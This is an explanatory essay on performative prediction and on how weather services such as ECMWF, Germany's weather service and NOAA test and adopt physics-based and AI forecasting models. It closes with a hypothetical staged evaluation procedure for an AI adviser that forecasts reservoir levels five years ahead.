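A published forecast can change the outcome even if no single authority decides anything. Households that hear about a likely water shortage may use less, and depositors who hear that their bank could fail may withdraw their money and make it fail. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model, people react to its predictions, and the data change.

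Suppose the true chance of a summer water shortage is 0.4 − 0.6p when the published forecast is p. If the adviser publishes 40%, people save so much water that the chance falls to 16%. If the adviser publishes 16% the next year, people save less and the chance rises to 30%. Further corrections bring the forecast closer to 25%, where the forecast and the resulting chance agree. If people reacted more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.6, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

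*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes a performatively stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged, from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error after people react. The two differ in the example. Publishing 25% is stable and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. Publishing 32% lowers the chance of a shortage to 21% and has a better expected score of 0.177, although the forecast is then too high. A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty, because a forecaster can improve the score by making the outcome easier to predict. Exaggerating happens to save water here, but in the bank example a forecaster could improve its score by causing a panic.

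Finding either kind of forecast requires evidence about how people react, which usually means publishing many forecasts and watching the results. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They also warn that in the worst case predictions may appear to come true among the people sampled while the wider population's reactions make them false. A successful trial in one town would then mislead forecasters about the whole region.

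A service can test a summer water forecast every year, so it could gradually learn how households respond. Ten-year forecasts provide too few tests for that, so the water authority would do better to ask for forecasts at several assumed levels of water use and later score the one whose assumed level was closest to actual use.

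## Criteria for putting a forecasting system into service

When a weather service builds a new model, it has to decide whether to replace one that people already rely on. ECMWF makes this decision once or twice a year for its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Since 2025, ECMWF and other services have also had to make this decision for AI models.

### From research to daily use

ECMWF calls each numbered version of the IFS a cycle. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) describes how a cycle goes from research to daily use in 9 to 12 months. Each cycle starts with about 100 separate changes by individual scientists. Testing them all at full detail would take too much computing power, so the early tests use a coarser version that needs less than a tenth as much.

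| Phase | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tests | Scientists compare each change with the current version over a recent summer and winter | 2 months |
| Merging | Staff combine the accepted changes step by step and test each combination | 2 months |
| Full-detail tests | The complete new version forecasts a past summer and winter | 2 months |
| Beta | The new version runs beside the current one, and staff can still correct it | 2 months |
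| Release candidate | ECMWF freezes the new version, and users try out its live forecasts | 1 month, or 3 for major changes |

The later tests cover about six months of weather because most improvements are small. According to Buizza and colleagues, it can take that long to show that a 0.5% change in a score isn't due to chance.

In the last two phases, the old and new versions forecast the same weather every day, which is known as parallel running. This avoids leakage and tests things that hindcasts can't, such as whether forecasts arrive on time and whether customers' software can read them. Before relying on the results, staff check that the production version gives exactly the same output as the research version. Otherwise a copying error could be mistaken for a change in skill.

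A few months of parallel running contain few severe storms, so forecasters also study individual cases. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) compares how the old system and Cycle 50r1, the 2026 upgrade, forecast a January storm in Sicily and a February snowstorm in the United States. Case studies can reveal odd behavior that doesn't show up in averages, but they are a poor way to rank models. ECMWF's physics-based model misplaced Hurricane Ida's 2021 landfall in Louisiana by 133 km in its 28 August forecast, and Pangu-Weather misplaced it by 73 km (McGovern, *Building Trust in AI models for Extreme Weather*). In forecasts made a day later, the errors were 8 km and 79 km. ECMWF therefore supplements its case studies with hindcasts and with statistics on similar but milder events.

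The decision to launch a cycle has no fixed numerical threshold. Buizza and colleagues list three grounds for launching one: better forecasts, a more realistic simulation of the Earth, or new products that users want. A cycle can go ahead with roughly unchanged scores if it makes later improvements possible.

ECMWF also needs a fallback. When Buizza and colleagues wrote, daily production used up to 85% of one of two identical computer clusters, so the other could take over without delaying the forecasts. The second cluster protects users from a hardware failure but not from a flaw in the new model, which may not be fixed until the next upgrade.

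### How to read a scorecard

A scorecard is a grid that compares a new version with the current one. The rows are quantities, such as temperature at a certain height, and the columns are regions and types of score. Each box has a row of symbols, one for each lead time. On ECMWF's scorecards, the color shows which version did better, darker shading means a larger difference, and highlighting marks statistically significant differences.

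A scorecard that covers 20 quantities, three regions, two scores and ten lead times makes 1,200 comparisons. Even if the two versions were equally good, about 60 of these would pass the usual 5% test by chance. They would also tend to cluster, because a version that scores well by chance at three days will often do so at four. A cluster of significant results is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the test allows for the number of comparisons.

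Counting improvements isn't enough to decide whether to adopt an upgrade either. Haiden and colleagues report that Cycle 49r1, the November 2024 upgrade, improved the CRPS in 73% of the comparisons on its ensemble scorecard. That percentage gives a small improvement in wind forecasts high above the Pacific the same weight as a large deterioration in temperature forecasts where millions of people live. ECMWF doesn't combine the comparisons into a weighted index because, as Buizza and colleagues explain, a single index could distort priorities and hide what had changed.

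The ensemble scorecard for Cycle 50r1 was mixed, as Chevallier and colleagues show:

| Quantity | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Temperature, humidity and cloud cover near the surface | 1–5% better |
| Temperature near the surface in the tropics | 1–5% worse |
| Wind near the surface, and rain | 1–3% worse |
| Wind higher up in the tropics | 1% worse |

Someone has to examine the forecasts behind the scores to judge whether such losses matter. The rain score fell because the new version forecast light rain too often. Its forecasts of more than 10 mm a day improved, so a flood forecaster would probably prefer it, but someone planning an outdoor event might not.

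The loss on wind was partly deliberate. Cycle 49r1 had improved the CRPS of one-day forecasts of Northern Hemisphere winter winds by 12%, partly by widening the ensemble spread. After its launch, ECMWF noticed that some ensemble members produced rather extreme scenarios, a side effect that Haiden and colleagues expected a later cycle to reduce. Cycle 50r1 narrowed the spread again, which made the score somewhat worse.

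A rule against making any forecasts worse would have blocked both upgrades. Buizza and colleagues argue that development would stagnate under such a rule, partly because errors in a model often cancel out, so correcting one can make the forecasts worse until someone corrects the other. The argument is reasonable, but developers could use it to excuse almost any bad result. It is more convincing when they explain why the forecasts got worse and say in advance what would show that they were wrong.

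### How ECMWF adopted its AI models

ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a machine-learned weather model that starts from the IFS's analysis. A 2026 presentation from GEWEX, an international climate research project, describes how ECMWF chose the first operational version. Developers trained many versions at a resolution of about 100 km and retrained the most promising at about 30 km. They then compared the finalists with the previous AIFS and the IFS.

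AIFS had run four times a day since October 2023, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). By the time it entered service on 25 February 2025, it had made about 2,000 live forecasts, but these covered only two winters, and the model changed during that period. Six months after AIFS entered service, ECMWF had to release another version to correct a problem with its rain forecasts. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, entered service on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) announced that it would run alongside the physics-based system, so users kept the forecasts they already knew.

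The AI models still had known weaknesses. *Machine Learning in NWP* (Magnusson, 2025) shows a two-day forecast of Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland and Britain in January 2025. AIFS placed the strongest winds better than the physics-based model did, but forecast them at only 33 m/s instead of 46 m/s. AIFS ENS sometimes produced snow where there should have been none, and it had problems over warm mountains after about day ten. ECMWF lists such faults on public pages that it updates with each release, so a forecaster can rely on AIFS for a storm's path and use another source for its peak winds.

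### When the starting data change

AIFS version 2 went live with Cycle 50r1 on 12 May 2026. It added forecasts of waves and snow cover, and its errors in wave height were about 10% smaller than those of the new IFS. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, also found that it represented the large-scale rising and sinking of tropical air more realistically, although this didn't directly improve its scores.

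The upgrade also showed that a machine-learned model can become less accurate when its input changes. Cycle 50r1 changed how the IFS represents sea ice and the ocean, which changed the analysis from which AIFS starts. When Clare and colleagues gave the new analysis to the old AIFS, its errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%.

To fix this, the developers retrained AIFS with about five months of test data from the new cycle. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, present two comparisons that appear to disagree:

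| Old AIFS starts from | New AIFS starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old analysis | New analysis | Mostly better in the first five days, but Arctic temperature errors up to 30% larger |
| New analysis | New analysis | New AIFS clearly better |

The first comparison shows what users would notice on the day of the switch. The second is the right one for deciding whether ECMWF should replace the old AIFS, because the old analysis would soon be unavailable.

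Part of the 30% loss may also come from the scoring, because each version was scored against its own starting analysis rather than a common reference. Chantry and colleagues report that the losses were less evident when the forecasts were scored against observations, and that AIFS ENS still generally beat the IFS on Arctic temperature. They also accept that version 2 hadn't fully learned the new conditions over sea ice. Its extra training data included only one winter month.

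### AICON and NOAA's models

Germany's weather service began running AICON around the clock on 2 September 2025 and put it into full operational use on 2 March 2026, after forecasters had evaluated it almost daily for six months. The service now bases its official weather warnings partly on AICON's forecasts.

Göcke and colleagues put preserving detail ahead of getting the best possible error scores. They first trained a coarse test version in the usual way, by penalizing errors over a full day of successive three-hour steps. It beat the physics-based ICON on most measures above the surface in the tropics and the Northern Hemisphere, but it lost detail at scales below about 1,000 km. They therefore trained the operational version on single three-hour steps, and it had mixed results against ICON.

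Forecasters judged AICON about as good as ICON for everyday use, though it tended to underestimate strong winds. They mainly examined forecasts for Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead. After about three days, AICON starts to predict unrealistically heavy rain at the same points along coastlines. The forecasters' review was unlikely to find this fault, which the developers identified by comparing longer forecasts with satellite data. An AI adviser could have a similar fault that appears only in its longer-range forecasts.

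The service expects a physics-based model to give exactly the same forecast each time it runs from the same data, as ICON does. The developers also dropped this requirement for AICON because meeting it would have taken too much computing. They did package the model with all its software in a container, which lets them run the same version on different machines.

NOAA put its own AI models into operation in December 2025. AIGFS, a version of GraphCast that NOAA trained further on its own analyses, makes a single forecast. AIGEFS is an ensemble, and HGEFS combines it with NOAA's physics-based ensemble. At launch, AIGFS forecast cyclone tracks better than the physics-based model at longer lead times, but it forecast cyclone intensity less accurately.

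### The position in late 2026

| System | What it forecasts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single and AIFS ENS | Weather up to 15 days ahead | In service since 2025; version 2 since May 2026 |
| AICON | Weather up to about a week ahead | In full service since March 2026 |
| AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS | Global weather | In service since December 2025 |
| AIFS-COMPO | Air pollution up to 10 days ahead | Experimental |
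| AIFS-SUBS | Weather up to six weeks ahead | Experimental |

ECMWF (2026) introduced AIFS-COMPO in October as a set of experimental charts. In November, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described starting real-time runs of another AI system, which forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis.

AIFS-SUBS is the closest of these to the problem of delayed outcomes. Schloer and colleagues found that it matched the physics-based ensemble from week two to week six. But skill at that range comes largely from events that happen only a few times a year, such as sudden warmings high above the Arctic, so ECMWF considers one year of forecasts too short for a full assessment. If a year isn't enough to fully assess six-week forecasts, a water authority has little reason to trust a one-year trial of an adviser that forecasts five years ahead.

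### Shared tests and the WMO

Each of these services tested its own model in its own way, which makes the results hard to compare. The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), linked to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), is meant to put AI and physics-based models through the same tests. WMO describes a plan that covers ordinary scores, physical consistency, extreme events and tropical cyclones. It gives special attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect. It also addresses the use of the same data for training and testing.

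McGovern says the project's archive holds one year of operational forecasts. A year is enough to compare models on everyday weather, but it contains few examples of any particular kind of disaster. The organizers planned to start publishing results in June 2026. They hope the project will support future verification standards for the WMO's Integrated Processing and Prediction System, through which national weather services share forecasts. A common standard would be especially useful to small weather services that lack the resources to test every model themselves.

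### Why suppliers shouldn't be the only testers

A supplier can exaggerate its system's performance without publishing false numbers. Bröcker and colleagues point out that it can choose the scores, variables and periods that make its system look best, then generalize from them. If a supplier compares its system with an equally good rival on 20 independent measures, there is a 40% chance that its system will come out significantly better on at least one of them, and the supplier can then advertise that result.

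Customers of a daily weather forecast would find out within weeks if it was unreliable. A supplier of five-year advice could sell several versions of its system before the first outcome is known, and then argue that the version that failed is obsolete. The staff who made claims about that version may also have left by then.

Independent testers can remove much of this freedom by choosing the measures before they see the results. Bröcker and colleagues suggest something like consumer reports, perhaps with professional societies checking models from both public and private suppliers. They also want tests that AI models do badly on, but admit that it isn't clear how to find such tests. Experts often notice faults by eye, such as rain over a desert, so a fully automatic test could miss them.

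Independence is often a matter of degree. ECMWF both builds and evaluates AIFS, though it publishes the system's faults and presents a yearly evaluation to its member states' Technical Advisory Committee. It also used to run other developers' AI models every day from its own analysis, which gave outsiders a useful comparison, but it ended this with the May upgrade (ECMWF, 2026). Brightband now ranks AI and physics-based models daily in its *Operational WeatherBench*. Brightband is a company in the AI weather business, but its ranking software is open, so others can check its calculations.

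The main objection to standard tests is that developers learn to pass them. Bröcker and colleagues warn that standardizing the data makes comparisons fairer but may encourage models that fit the benchmark too closely, and they offer no solution. The effect can be large even without cheating. Suppose a developer tries 50 equally good versions of an adviser on the same 400 questions, and the difference in Brier score between each version and a reference forecast has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. If the chance errors in the versions' scores are independent, the best version will appear to improve the Brier score by about 0.017 more than it really does, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading systems.

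This objection is weaker for weather forecasting, because every day brings new weather that no developer has seen, so a live ranking is much harder to overfit than a fixed set of past events. Questions that take five years to resolve can't be replaced nearly as fast. Testers could keep some questions secret and limit how often a developer may submit a system, but each test would still reveal some information. That is a reason to test less often and with fresh questions, rather than to go back to the supplier's own figures.

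### A constructed procedure for five-year advice

The following hypothetical procedure adapts the practices above to an AI adviser that forecasts reservoir levels up to five years ahead. No weather service or regulator uses it, and its thresholds are judgments that others might reasonably set higher or lower.

The evaluator, who works for neither the supplier nor the water authority, selects several hundred reservoirs run by other authorities. Those authorities don't see the forecasts, so the advice can't change the outcomes. Once a year, the adviser forecasts whether each reservoir will fall below a certain level within one, two and five years. For each period, the evaluator chooses a level that about 15% of comparable reservoirs fell below in the past.

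| Stage | Earliest start | Evidence required | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Immediately | Written claims that someone can check | None |
| Shadow running | After screening | Acceptable hindcasts, with leakage controls, and logical checks | None; planners don't see the forecasts |
| Limited use | After 2 years | Two yearly rounds of one-year forecasts that pass the threshold | Reversible decisions, such as the order of leak repairs |
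| Wider use | After 3 years | Two rounds of two-year forecasts that pass | Preparations for large projects, such as designs and land purchases |
| Full use | After 7 years | Three rounds of five-year forecasts that pass | Main forecast for large projects |

At every stage, the adviser has to beat both the past frequency for comparable reservoirs and the authority's current planning method as reference forecasts. The current method corresponds to the old model in parallel running. An adviser that beats only the past frequency could still be worse than the method it would replace.

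To meet the threshold, the adviser must have a Brier skill of at least 5%, which rules out improvements too small to matter. The 95% confidence interval for that skill must also lie entirely above zero, to guard against mistaking luck for skill.

Suppose an adviser is perfectly calibrated and gives half the reservoirs a 4% chance and the other half 26%. Its expected Brier score is 0.1154, compared with 0.1275 for always forecasting 15%, so its skill is 9.5%. With 300 independent cases, it has about an 80% chance of passing against that reference forecast. An adviser with no skill has a 2.5% chance of passing, but if ten such advisers applied, there would be a 22% chance that at least one would pass. The evaluator should therefore count every applicant, including those that withdraw.

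Reservoirs share droughts, so 300 of them won't provide 300 independent cases. If the score differences have a correlation of only 0.01 between reservoirs, even an unlimited number of reservoirs would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the good adviser would pass just 37% of the time. More rounds help, but five-year periods that start a year apart have four years in common. The confidence interval has to allow for this, and full use may come much later than year seven. Until then, the authority shouldn't build a $200 million reservoir on the basis of the adviser's forecast alone.

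The evaluator also makes a scorecard by region, reservoir size and lead time. If the adviser is significantly worse than a reference forecast in one region, after allowing for the number of comparisons, the authority can't use the adviser there but can still use it elsewhere. Engineers review the adviser's most alarming forecasts and the explanations for them, whether or not a shortage followed.

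The authority keeps running its current method every year, even after full approval. If the adviser's skill over the latest two rounds falls below zero, the authority moves it back one stage. If the confidence interval for that skill lies entirely below zero, the authority stops using the adviser. Running the current method as a fallback takes staff time, but without it, planners may no longer know how to do the work themselves when they need to.

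### Archives and new versions

The evaluator archives each forecast with the exact question, the date, the adviser's settings and the documents it received. Because an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, the archive includes several runs. Weather services have shown that long-term archives are practical. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes a shared collection of ensemble forecasts from the world's main weather centers that has lasted two decades.

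The archive must also contain a working copy of the model, which is harder to provide. A container like AICON's would help, but many suppliers run their language models on their own computers and eventually switch them off. The contract would have to require the supplier to keep each approved version available until the outcomes of its five-year forecasts are known.

The working copy makes it possible to test whether a new version deserves the old one's record. On the same day, both versions answer the same open questions using the same documents. Let d be the root mean square difference between their forecasts. Whatever the outcomes turn out to be, the two Brier scores on those questions satisfy

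√(Brier score of the new version) ≤ √(Brier score of the old version) + d.

The evaluator can therefore limit the possible damage without waiting five years. If the old version has a skill of 9.5%, as in the example, the limits are:

| Typical difference between versions | Worst possible Brier score | Worst possible skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1154 | 9.5% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.1223 | 4.1% |
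| 2 percentage points | 0.1294 | −1.5% |

A new version keeps the old one's record only if d is at most one percentage point. Otherwise it starts again at shadow running, and the old version stays in service. Most changes would do much less harm than the worst case, so this rule will hold back some good versions. A weaker rule would hold back fewer of them, but it would rely on the supplier's assurance that the new version is better.

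Even if the typical difference between the two versions is one point across 300 questions, a single forecast could still change by 17 points. The authority should therefore also compare the two versions' forecasts for its own reservoir. If they fall on opposite sides of its 20% threshold for building, engineers should find out why before anyone acts on either.

A change in the adviser's inputs also counts as a new version, even if the model stays the same. The old AIFS got worse when its starting data changed, and an adviser could get worse if its supplier switched to a different search engine or rainfall database.

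The evaluator compares each new version with the version that produced the record, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise five successive changes of one point could add up to five points, and the latest version would be credited with a record that came mostly from earlier ones. If a supplier releases a substantially different model every year and retires the old one, none of its models will reach full use. The authority would then have to pay the supplier to keep an older model running or limit the adviser to reversible decisions.
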